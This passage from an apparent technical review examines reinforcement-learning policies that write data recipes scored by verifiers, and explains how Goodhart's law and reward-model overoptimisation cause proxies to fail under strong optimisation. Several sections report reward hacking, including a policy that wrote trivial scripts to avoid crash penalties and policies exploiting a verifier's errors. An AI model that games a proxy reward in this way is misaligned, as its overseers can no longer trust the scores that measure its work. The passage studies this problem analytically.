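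Recipe 5 gets an advantage of zero, so the update does not discourage its irrelevant data. If recipe 8 had run and also produced off-task data, the mean would have risen to 0.525, and both off-task recipes would have had an advantage of about −0.38. So while crashes are common, a recipe can look acceptable just by running, and the quality of its data matters more once most scripts work.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify noise later in training, when the rewards are closer together. Suppose the eight rewards are 0.95, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.90, 0.87, 0.86 and 0.80. The differences between them are a tenth of those in the table, but the advantages are the same, so the policy update is just as strong. The standard deviation is 0.05 and the sampling error at this reward level is about 0.03, so noise would account for roughly a third of the variance in the rewards, and the policy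 would be learning partly from which examples happened to be in the sample.

The last term in the objective is the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy can move from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as training raises the verifier's score. The reference policy is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty does not make the verifier more accurate.

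Each training step applies this procedure to 16 tasks at once. Chen and colleagues made one pass over the 5,000 tasks. The average reward rose during training, and the spread of the rewards shrank.

### How well the verifier predicts benchmark scores

To validate the verifier, Chen and colleagues built 8 to 12 datasets of fixed size for each held-out task. They drew some directly from the task's sources and selected others from the pooled sources by answer length. They fine-tuned a model on each dataset and compared its benchmark score with the verifier's grade. The correlation between the two averaged 0.59 but varied widely by task: 0.83 on CHID, 0.63 on both PHYSICS and LiveCodeBench, 0.59 on AIME, 0.52 on ClimaQA and 0.34 on OpenFinData.

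The verifier was more consistent than the four existing measures of data quality that Chen and colleagues also tested. The best of these, a reward model that rates the quality of answers, had an average correlation of 0.42. A popular measure of how difficult instructions are to follow had a correlation of −0.48 on AIME, so a policy trained to maximise it might have learned to choose worse data. But on ClimaQA, all four measures had higher correlations than the verifier, from 0.66 to 0.91.

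With so few datasets, each correlation is very uncertain. On AIME, a correlation of 0.59 with the published p-value of 0.04 implies 12 datasets. The usual way to get a 95% confidence interval is to convert the correlation to $z = \operatorname{artanh}(0.59) \approx 0.68$, add and subtract $1.96/\sqrt{12-3} \approx 0.65$, and convert back. This gives an interval from about 0.02 to 0.87, so the verifier could be almost useless on AIME or an excellent guide. Combining all six tasks gives an interval of roughly 0.38 to 0.77, but this assumes that the true correlation is the same for every task and that the datasets are independent. They are not fully independent, since some come from the same pool.

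All this is decent evidence that the verifier can distinguish better datasets from worse ones when people assemble them from existing sources. The policy's recipes, by contrast, often contain new examples written by a language model, and the policy has been trained over many rounds to write recipes that pass the verifier's checks.

### Verifier scores beside downstream scores

Chen and colleagues compared DataChef's recipes with those of four other systems. Each cell in the table below gives the verifier's average score for 32 recipes, then the benchmark score of a model trained on one recipe. "Qwen3-Next with Kimi-K2" is the pair of models that wrote the warm-up examples. The last row gives the correlation between the two numbers across the five systems, calculated from the published scores.

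| Recipes by | PHYSICS | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | ClimaQA | OpenFinData | CHID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 11.0 / 5.9 | 31.5 / 13.3 | 24.3 / 8.0 | 20.6 / 35.6 | 34.9 / 23.8 | 1.1 / 12.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 19.7 / 9.0 | 35.4 / 20.0 | 19.3 / 9.7 | 18.3 / 41.8 | 51.5 / 46.5 | 23.1 / 3.9 |
| Qwen3-Next with Kimi-K2 | 48.7 / 8.9 | 78.3 / 23.3 | 39.2 / 7.4 | 41.5 / 42.6 | 54.7 / 64.0 | 8.6 / 4.1 |
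| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.7 / 9.2 | 80.7 / 30.0 | 53.6 / 9.1 | 58.4 / 44.3 | 54.9 / 61.8 | 29.7 / 21.9 |
| DataChef | 61.4 / 8.7 | 84.7 / 30.0 | 45.8 / 9.1 | 57.3 / 42.1 | 67.0 / 63.9 | 7.9 / 20.5 |
| *Correlation* | 0.67 | 0.90 | −0.03 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.17 |

The caveat about PHYSICS, that only the verifier's average includes failed recipes, applies to every cell. A system whose scripts crash half the time but score 80 when they run averages 40, the same as a system whose scripts always run and score 40. The downstream score would depend only on the recipes that ran. So a low correlation in this table could mean that the verifier is wrong about the data, or just that some systems write less reliable code. With five systems per task, it could also be chance.

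On AIME and OpenFinData, systems with higher verifier scores tended to produce better models. On LiveCodeBench there was no relation, and Kimi-K2 had the lowest verifier average but the highest benchmark score. The correlation on PHYSICS falls to 0.05 when one weak system, Qwen3-32B, is removed.

The oddest results are on CHID, where the base model scores 14.2 without fine-tuning and three of the five systems produced recipes that lowered that score. The scripts for these recipes ran, and the sources contained good data, since a model trained on the best single source scored 70.3. Kimi-K2's recipes had the second-highest verifier average and the lowest benchmark score, even though the verifier had done best on CHID in the validation experiment.

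DataChef did better downstream than Qwen3-Next and Kimi-K2 used together, the models it was first trained to imitate. Chen and colleagues express each downstream score as a percentage of the score from the best single source. On that scale, DataChef led by 10.7 points on the three tasks from familiar fields (89.3 against 78.6) and by 7.4 on the three from new fields (75.4 against 68.0). It came within two points of Gemini 3 Pro on both sets. But all of the lead in new fields comes from CHID, where the two systems' verifier scores were about equal. On ClimaQA and OpenFinData, DataChef's verifier scores were 16 and 12 points higher, but its downstream scores were slightly lower. None of these differences is secure, because there were only six held-out tasks and each result comes from one trained model.

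### The "Oracle" results

DataChef's best-known result is a score of 66.7 on AIME 2025, compared with 33.3 for the reference built on expert-curated data. It does not come from a typical recipe. Chen and colleagues label it "Oracle", a word that usually means choosing the best option with knowledge of the true scores. They did something else:

1. The policy wrote 32 recipes for the benchmark.
2. The verifier's scores narrowed these to the top 8.
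3. A human expert read the 8 and chose one, checking that the data had the same format as the benchmark, that questions included any text needed to answer them, and that the steps of the pipeline made sense.
4. The team trained a model on that recipe.

The random working recipe for AIME produced a model that scored 30.0, less than half as much. The verifier had probably given that recipe a high grade too. DataChef's average grade on AIME was 84.7 out of 100 with failures counted as zero, so at least 28 of the 32 recipes must have run, and the working ones must have averaged 84.7 or more. If recipes with grades in that range can produce scores of both 30.0 and 66.7, the verifier's grades do little to separate good recipes from excellent ones. A plausible reason is that once nearly every example passes, the grades can barely differ, and the remaining differences between recipes may lie in things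 the verifier does not grade, such as difficulty and variety.

Two recipes are too few to prove this, however. The random one might have been among the lowest-graded, so the verifier could have predicted some of the gap. The expert might have been lucky, particularly on a benchmark with 30 problems. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the verifier's shortlist from that of the expert's choice, because it does not include a model trained on the highest-graded recipe. Training on all 32 recipes for each of the six tasks would settle most of these questions. At the earlier estimate of 1.2 GPU-hours per recipe, that would take about 230 GPU-hours, less than a quarter of what the reinforcement learning used.

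The gain from selection was also much smaller on other benchmarks. The selected recipes scored 10.4 on PHYSICS and 10.3 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 8.7 and 9.1 for the random ones. The expert-curated reference scored 20.8 and 25.7. The published average for the three familiar fields is 130.3% of the best single source, but 111% without AIME.

### What reinforcement learning added

Chen and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to see how much each contributed, but they report the results only as verifier scores. The experiments therefore show how much each part raises the policy's verifier score, but not whether it improves the models trained on the data.

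Reinforcement learning raised the average verifier score by 3.6 points for an 8-billion-parameter version of the policy and by 3.7 points for the 32-billion-parameter one. The gains came mainly from the new fields. The detailed comparison used the smaller version:

| Training | Familiar fields | New fields |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without warm-up | 32.9 | 23.9 |
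| Warm-up, then the same reward for every valid recipe | 62.7 | 44.1 |
| Warm-up, then the verifier's reward | 63.2 | 46.8 |

In the third row, the team replaced the verifier's grade with a constant reward of 1.0 for any recipe that produced valid data, so better data earned no extra reward. The policy still came within 0.5 points of the full method in familiar fields and within 2.7 in new ones. Chen and colleagues call this a noticeable drop, but it is only weak evidence for their conclusion that the policy relies on the verifier's grades. Averaged over all six tasks, the untrained model scores 4.8 and the full method 55.0. Reinforcement learning accounts for 3.6 points of that rise, and the constant reward would have produced about 2 of them. Most of the remaining rise comes from imitating larger models.

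Even the 3.6 points are uncertain. Suppose individual recipes' scores have a standard deviation of 30 points. This is a guess, but not an extreme one when failures count as zero. The difference between two averages of 192 recipes would then have a standard error of about 3 points. Both sizes of policy improved by nearly the same amount, which is some reassurance.

DataChef's policy has gained only a few points of proxy reward, so it has had little opportunity to exploit the verifier's mistakes. Its reasonable downstream scores do not show what would happen after ten times as much training.

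The policy trained without the warm-up wrote short, simple scripts and used fewer complex operations. Chen and colleagues suspect *reward hacking*, meaning that the policy earned reward in a way its designers did not intend. On this account, it wrote trivial scripts because they rarely crash and so avoid the penalty. This is plausible, but it is a different problem from over-optimising the verifier, because these recipes had low verifier scores, about half those of the full method. The policy seems to have settled into avoiding penalties before it learned how to earn high scores.

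Another experiment suggests that much of the verifier's score depends on coding ability. When Kimi-K2 wrote the code for plans by the untrained Qwen3-32B, the average score rose from 22.3 to 40.3 in familiar fields and from 18.9 to 33.1 in new ones, even though the planner was the same. A policy can therefore raise its proxy reward a lot by writing code that runs, without learning anything about which data is best.

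The only limitation Chen and colleagues state is that using a language model as judge, which makes the method widely applicable, may reduce precision in niche tasks. They suggest developing specialised evaluators.

### Rewarding the estimated influence of each example

Other researchers have trained data policies with rewards that depend more directly on the model that will learn from the data. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OPTIMSYN*, trained a language model to write rubrics for generating data. The policy reads a source document, such as a chapter of a history book or a medical guideline, and writes instructions for turning it into a good training example. A larger model follows the instructions and writes one question with an answer. The training algorithm is again GRPO, but the reward is

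$$
R = V \cdot \mathrm{IF} - \lambda\,(1 - V),
$$

where $V$ is 1 if the example passes basic checks of format, triviality and safety, and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. $\mathrm{IF}$ is an influence estimate. It compares the new example with a set of target questions, and includes an adjustment for Adam, the optimiser used in the fine-tuning.

Unlike DataChef's verifier, this reward depends on the *target model*, the model that will train on the data. An example that teaches the model nothing useful should score low even if it is correct and well written. But the reward still has the usual weaknesses of influence estimates. Xu and colleagues point out that the ranking of examples can change as training proceeds, and that the scores can favour lessons already well represented in the data.

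Fan and colleagues checked the estimate by fine-tuning models on random subsets of 2,000 or 4,000 generated examples. A curve fitted to the subsets' influence scores explained 57% and 54% of the variation in accuracy, better than the 35% implied by DataChef's average correlation. The subsets also came from the system's own output. But random subsets of one pool are fairly similar to each other, and the curve flattened at high scores, which are what an optimiser would aim for. More encouragingly, when the policy wrote 10 or 15 rubrics per document instead of 5, reward and downstream accuracy both rose.

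The reward uses benchmark questions, though not measured benchmark scores. For medicine, the target questions were the test questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark that Fan and colleagues also used to evaluate the result. The reward therefore favoured data that would help with those questions, so the rise from 51.5 to 58.8 on MedQA is weak evidence of improvement on new questions. The gain on PubMedQA, from 65.9 to 80.7, is better evidence because its questions were not in the target set.

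### Learning from models that someone has trained

*Data Mixing Agent* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses measurements instead of the predictions that DataChef uses. It chooses mixtures for *continual pretraining*, in which developers train an existing model on a new subject while trying to preserve its earlier abilities. The agent is a tiny network of 2.1 million parameters. At regular intervals during training, it takes the earlier mixtures and the model's progress as input and sets the shares of 52 domains for the next interval.

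To teach the agent, Yang and colleagues generated 384 random sequences of mixtures and trained a small model on each. Each time the mixture changed, they measured the average log-probability the model gave to the correct answers on general-knowledge questions from MMLU and problems from MATH. This took 1,996 GPU-hours, nearly twice as many as DataChef's reinforcement learning, but training the agent on the results took less than ten minutes.

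The agent learns from a fixed collection of past runs, so it cannot test new mixtures during training. It relies on a second network to estimate the value of each choice, and that network could badly overrate mixtures unlike any in the collection. Yang and colleagues therefore used Conservative Q-Learning, an algorithm that lowers the estimated value of choices the collection does not cover.

The agent therefore uses real measurements twice. It learns from models that Yang and colleagues actually trained, and when it guides a new model, it receives that model's own results on the same kinds of questions. The method still involves some prediction, because these results are log-probabilities instead of benchmark accuracies and the training runs used small models. Yang and colleagues then tested the agent on models with 3 billion parameters. They also measured the effect of reinforcement learning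 on downstream performance, a comparison missing for DataChef. In the six mathematics comparisons, reinforcement learning raised the average over 12 benchmarks by 0.3 to 2.1 points over an agent that had only supervised training. The model with the largest gain averaged 47.0 with the full agent and 44.0 with a mixture chosen by RegMix.

*Holistic Data Scheduler for LLM Pre-training via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy that also changes the mixture during training, but takes its reward from the pretraining run. The reward combines the variety of vocabulary in the data, how training on one domain affects the loss on others, and the size of the model's weights as a sign of stability. The losses and weights are measured on the model during training, but none of the three parts is a benchmark score. In tests on the Pile, the scheduler needed 44% fewer training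 steps to match the final validation result of the next best method, and it improved results on MMLU by 7.2%. Using this reward assumes that variety, helpful interactions between domains and stable weights lead to a better model, so a policy that pushed any of them too far could raise its reward without improving the benchmark score.

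## Why does a good predictor fail when it is optimised hard?

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In recipe search, the regularity is that recipes with higher predicted scores tend to produce better models, and the pressure comes from choosing or writing recipes because their predicted scores are high.

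A predictor can fail in several ways when it is optimised hard. Some only make it overestimate how well the chosen data will work, while others can make the resulting models worse. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants, which often occur together.

### The four variants in a data recipe

*Regressional Goodhart* comes from noise. If a predictor equals true quality plus random error, the recipes with the highest predictions tend to be good, but they also tend to have errors that raise their predictions. DataChef's grades have a standard error of 5 points at a 60% pass rate, so the verifier would overrate the highest-graded of eight equally good recipes by about 7 points on average, just because of which examples were sampled. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that every inexact measure has this problem to some degree.

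*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when the search reaches recipes unlike those the predictor was accurate on. The fitted formula may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to part of a curve. Or the relation itself may change at some point, as in the earlier invented example when the search proposed a mixture without books.

*Causal Goodhart* occurs when someone changes a feature that is correlated with quality but does not cause it. Careful authors tend to write solutions that are both tidy and instructive, so tidiness is a sign of useful data. A recipe that filters for tidy solutions will find more work by careful authors, but a recipe that uses a language model to tidy up careless solutions may produce data that looks better without teaching the small model anything extra. This difference matters for DataChef because its validation datasets involved only selection, whereas the policy's scripts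 can also rewrite the data.

*Adversarial Goodhart* involves an agent whose aims differ from those of the person using the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant include in this category the "cobra effect", named after a story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred them to collect the reward. A recipe policy is in a similar position, because its training rewards only high grades. If a recipe generates answers with a model that makes the same mistakes as DataChef's verifier, the wrong answers will match the verifier's own and pass its check. This can happen without the policy planning to deceive.

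### How much is lost to noise

The loss from regressional Goodhart is easy to calculate if a recipe's true quality (its expected downstream score) and its predicted score are *jointly normal*. This means that both follow bell curves and have a straight-line relation with normally distributed scatter. If their correlation is $\rho$, a recipe whose prediction is $z$ standard deviations above average has an expected true quality $\rho z$ standard deviations above average.

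Take $\rho = 0.59$, the average correlation for DataChef's verifier, and suppose that someone keeps the recipe with the highest prediction:

| Recipes compared | Prediction for the winner | Expected true quality | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 1.22 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.91 | 1.33 |

All figures are in standard deviations above the average recipe. The second column is the average maximum of as many draws from a normal distribution as there are candidates, and the third is 0.59 times the second. Going from 32 candidates to 1,000 widens the gap between predicted and true quality by 0.48, but true quality still rises by 0.69. If this gap were the only problem, a developer should always take the recipe with the highest prediction and expect its true quality to be lower than predicted.

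The chosen recipe could still be a bad one. With 32 candidates, it would be worse than average about 8% of the time.

The table measures each quantity in its own standard deviations. In raw points, the shortfall depends on how the predictor is scaled. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for a predictor $\hat X$ equal to true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. With both averages set to zero, it is

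$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \hat x\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

The fraction of a predicted advantage that is real equals $\rho^2$, which is 35% at a correlation of 0.59. A recipe predicted to beat the average by 10 points would beat it by 3.5. A regression fitted to enough measured scores already includes this correction, because it predicts the average score for recipes of a given kind, but a language model's grades don't include it.

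Selection also makes the remaining candidates harder to rank. In the same normal model, the correlation is 0.59 across all recipes, but only 0.25 within the top 1 in 32 and 0.19 within the top 1 in 1,000. The best recipes differ little in predicted score, so noise accounts for more of the differences, even though the predictor is no less accurate on any individual recipe. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that with normal errors this correlation eventually goes to zero, but extremely slowly, so they call it only a very weak form of Goodhart's law.

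### When more selection makes the result worse

For true quality to fall, the errors must have some other shape, or must depend on the recipe in an unfortunate way.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is an error independent of it. They examine what happens when someone keeps only the candidates with the highest $M$ and makes that fraction smaller and smaller. The outcome depends on the *tails* of the distributions of $G$ and $\xi$, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare.

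If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error has an exponential tail, the average goal rises with selection and then stays flat. Selecting harder after that yields larger errors but no better results. With a power-law error, whose extreme values are much more common, the average goal rises and then falls sharply, back to where it was without selection. A power-law error can be so large that the difference between a good and a bad candidate no longer matters, and selecting the highest $M$ then means selecting on random error alone.

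When the goal also has a power-law tail, the result depends on which tail is thicker. If the probability density of the goal falls as $g^{-\gamma}$ and that of the error as $x^{-\beta}$, a smaller exponent means a thicker tail. When the goal has the thicker tail ($\gamma < \beta$), the measure and the goal agree almost perfectly among the top candidates. When the error has the thicker tail ($\gamma > \beta$), they become negatively correlated among the top candidates, so those with higher scores tend to be worse. This is because a poor candidate needs a bigger error to reach the top, and a power-law error that exceeds a high threshold tends to exceed it by a lot.

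The same effect occurs in a simple invented case with no infinite tail. Suppose a predictor equals true quality exactly, except that for one recipe in 1,000 a fault adds 10 to 100 standard deviations to the score, regardless of quality. The best of 32 recipes by this predictor is on average 2.0 standard deviations better than the average recipe. With 1,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance that the fault affects at least one, and the winner's average advantage drops to 1.2 standard deviations. With 10,000, an affected recipe almost certainly wins, and it is barely better than average. A validation experiment with 12 datasets would have only about a 1% chance of including an affected one, so the predictor would normally pass with a correlation of 1.

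DataChef's grades for working recipes lie between 0 and 1, so their errors cannot strictly follow a power law. But the failure in the example only requires a rare fault that raises a bad recipe's grade above those of the good ones. Influence estimates based on raw products of gradients have no fixed upper limit, so a few training examples with huge gradients could be a bigger problem for them.

Errors that depend on quality can do more damage than independent ones. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's analysis, independent errors with a bounded goal lead at worst to a return to average. They also construct a case in which the worst options have the thickest error tails. As selection becomes stricter, the average goal falls without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a case in which large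 errors go with low values of the goal. Optimisation then drives the goal to zero, and a lighter error tail makes it fall faster, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest. So it matters which recipes a predictor makes large errors on, as well as how often it makes them.

Optimising a predictor can reduce the true gain even without random error, if the predicted score keeps rising with a feature after the feature has stopped helping. Suppose that a recipe rewrites a share $s$ of its examples with a language model, and that the true gain is $10s - 10s^2$ points. Some rewriting makes the data clearer, but too much makes the examples alike. Four test recipes that rewrite 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% of their examples gain 0, 0.9, 1.6 and 2.1 points. A straight line fits these results with a correlation of 0.99 and predicts a gain of 7.1 points from rewriting everything. The true gain peaks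 at 2.5 points when half the examples are rewritten, and falls to zero when all of them are. Gao and colleagues describe the same problem with answer length. Longer answers may be better within the training data, so a predictor learns to score length highly, and optimisation then produces answers that are far too long.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of a recommendation algorithm shows how large the gap between a measure and its goal can become. The measure underestimated how strongly earlier recommendations would shape a user's preferences. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the version that scored highest on the measure, at 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while another version scored 56,539 on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe this simple model as suggestive, not as compelling evidence about real systems.

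### A geometric explanation

The examples so far involve choosing from a fixed set of candidates. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains how a decline can arise when training gradually changes a policy.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation. All possible policies then form a *polytope*, a shape with flat faces like a cut gem, and the true reward and the proxy reward each increase steadily in a direction of their own across it. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy reward's direction also raises the true reward at first. Eventually the path reaches a face and has to turn to follow it. The new direction still raises the proxy reward, but it may lower the true reward.

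Here is an invented example with a recipe policy that can write only three recipes:

| | Recipe A | Recipe B | Recipe C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor's grade | 90 | 80 | 40 |
| Downstream score | 35 | 40 | 15 |

The possible policies form a triangle, with one recipe at each corner. At first the policy writes each recipe a third of the time, so its average grade is 70 and downstream score 30. The grade rises fastest if A and B become more probable and C less so. When the probability of C reaches zero, the policy writes A 56% of the time and B 44%. The average grade is now 86 and the downstream score has risen to 37. From here the policy can raise its grade only by replacing B with A. Once it writes only A, the grade has climbed to 90 but the downstream score has fallen to 35.

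The two reward directions are only about 22 degrees apart, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.93 across policies spread evenly over the triangle. The decline comes late because the predictor matches the benchmark on the large difference between C and the other two. Once training has gained all it can from that difference, only the smaller difference between A and B is left, and the predictor ranks those two in the wrong order.

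Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees. They created proxy rewards by blending the true reward with a random one, then optimised them to different degrees. The true reward rose and later fell in 19.3% of the experiments. A decline was more likely when the angle was larger or the optimisation was stronger. A stopping rule based on a known limit for the angle prevented every decline, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

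The 19.3% depends on how the team generated its environments and rewards, so it is not an estimate for language models or data recipes. The geometry is more general, because the average score of a policy that writes one recipe per task is exactly linear in the recipes' probabilities, as in the triangle.

### The first measured curves

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this effect in language models. They studied *reward models*, which learn from human comparisons to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Developers often use a reward model's score to train a chatbot. To find out when this training starts to do harm, researchers would need people to rate the chatbot's answers at many stages of optimisation, which would be very expensive.

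The solution was to use a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and its score counted as the truth. The experiment then went as follows:

1. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred.
2. The researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
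3. They optimised the answers of a language model against each proxy, usually with a model of 1.2 billion parameters.
4. They compared the proxy's score with the gold score as optimisation went on.

They used two kinds of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers to a question and the proxy picks the one it rates highest. Its KL divergence from ordinary sampling has a simple formula:

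$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n = 32$ this is $3.47 - 0.97 \approx 2.5$ nats. For $n = 1{,}000$ it is 5.9 nats, and for $n = 60{,}000$, the largest $n$ that Gao and colleagues tried, it is 10.0 nats.

The gold score typically rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the following curves fitted the results well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

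Here $R$ is the improvement in gold score over the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that differ between the two methods. The larger $\beta$ is relative to $\alpha$, the sooner the decline begins. Setting the slope to zero gives the position and height of each peak:

| Method | Distance $d$ at the peak | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | $\alpha/(2\beta)$ | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ |
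| Reinforcement learning | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ | $\beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |

For example, suppose that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 candidates. Choosing the best of 32 candidates raises the gold score by 1.08, the best of 1,400 by 1.25 and the best of 60,000 by 1.16. In this case the first 32 candidates give most of the benefit, and going well past the peak does only moderate harm.

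Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 and found that the formula still predicted the gold score.

The gold score's pattern of rise and fall appears only in the average over many questions. For example, one question was what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge. Among 100, it was a tornado, which had a higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). With 30,000 answers, the gold score rose again, to 0.55.

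Larger proxies allowed more optimisation and higher gold scores, mainly because $\beta$ shrank as the proxies grew. More training data also helped, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training a proxy on four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not improve it. Enlarging the optimised language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters reduced the benefit of optimisation, because the larger model started out better. With the larger model, the gold score did not peak noticeably earlier, and the gap between proxy and gold scores did not widen.

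Gao and colleagues also tested the usual safeguard, a penalty on KL divergence during reinforcement learning. At any given distance from the starting model, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect was the same as stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. If it also holds for recipes, DataChef's KL penalty may have kept the policy closer to its starting point, but it would not have made a policy at a given distance any better. The result is compatible with *Olmix*, where a KL penalty did improve the final mixture, because the exact search without a penalty may have gone past the point where actual performance peaked. In that case, stopping earlier would help.

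KL divergence is only a rough measure of optimisation pressure. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a value that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning initially had a larger gap between the scores and then reached a higher peak gold score.

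Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants in terms of variants of Goodhart's law. From the start, the gold score rises less than the proxy score, which they attribute to noise that affects $\alpha$. They think $\beta$ mostly represents extremal Goodhart, because normally distributed noise alone would let the gold score keep rising with the proxy score. They do not expect the experiments to include adversarial Goodhart, since the models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warn that the curves might not hold for more capable models.

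### How much optimisation the data can support

Although Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, they could not find a clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ the KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}.$$

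The formula combines two limits. First, if true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, no policy within a distance $K$ can improve the average by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. When choosing the best of 32 answers, this limit is 2.23 standard deviations, and even a perfect predictor achieves only 2.07. The second limit comes from the data. In the theoretical model, each answer's reward is independent, so $M$ comparisons give information about at most $2M$ answers. The best possible result is to find the highest-reward answer among those, and the expected maximum of $2M$ normal draws grows only as $\sqrt{\ln M}$.

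Gao and colleagues' curves describe how far someone can optimise a given proxy. Aouad and colleagues argue that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the budget would then require squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the peak average gold score when choosing from up to 8,192 candidates per question. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. But $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, which was not significantly different from the result for $\sqrt{\ln M}$. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted better than $\ln M$ when the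 labels had no noise. The fits were somewhat looser with noisy labels, where about a third of the preferences differed from the noiseless ones. The evidence is therefore strong that returns diminish roughly logarithmically, but weaker for the exact formula.

In place of reinforcement learning, Aouad and colleagues gave more weight to answers with high proxy scores in a fixed collection. Their experiments did not train a policy or use human preferences. The theory also explains why true reward levels off better than it explains why true reward falls. Its ideal proxy gives each answer its expected reward given the data, and optimising that proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward, so a decline requires a proxy with worse errors.

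### What carries over to recipes

Unlike a chatbot's answer, which gets both its proxy score and its true score directly, a recipe gets its true score only after someone trains a model on the dataset and tests it. Training and small benchmarks add noise to the measured score, which lowers its correlation with the predictions. If noise made up 20% of the variance in the measured scores, a correlation of 0.59 would correspond to $0.59/\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.66$ with the expected score. The recipe predicted to be best of 32 would then be 1.37 standard deviations above average instead of 1.22. The calculation still applies, provided that the correlation comes from recipes like those being compared.

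The training run also makes causal mistakes easier to make. A judge reads the data itself, but a benchmark measures only what the data changed in the model, so data that looks good may change the model little, for instance because the model has already learned the material. Reward models have a similar problem telling style from substance, but they are trained on comparisons of the kind of outputs they will score, whereas DataChef's verifier relies on its rubric.

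A recipe also controls thousands of examples at once, which reduces some errors but not others. When a judge averages 100 grades, independent mistakes largely cancel, and the average has a nearly normal error. One strange example that the judge overrates, like the tornado answer, therefore barely raises the recipe's score. But if a script rewrites every example in a style that the judge overrates by 10 points, the average is 10 points too high however many examples the judge grades. The main risk for recipes is therefore an error that a script can repeat across the whole dataset.

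KL divergence is even harder to interpret here because DataChef's penalty applies to the text of the plan and script, not to the dataset. If a policy at first includes a rewriting step in half its recipes and later in all of them, that choice alone adds only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, yet it could replace all 10,000 examples in a dataset. Renaming the variables in a script could add many nats without changing the data. The KL distances at which Gao and colleagues' gold scores peaked therefore cannot be used as limits for a recipe policy.

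The data budget of Aouad and colleagues does not transfer directly either. *Olmix* recommends 75 small runs, and $\ln 75$ is about 4.3, but that does not mean a search should stop at 4.3 nats. Their theory assumes that comparing some answers gives no information about the rest, whereas a regression on mixtures works because similar mixtures usually give similar losses. More generally, the information behind a predictor should still limit how much any search can gain from it. If nobody has fitted a judge to downstream scores, there is no $M$ to put into the formula.

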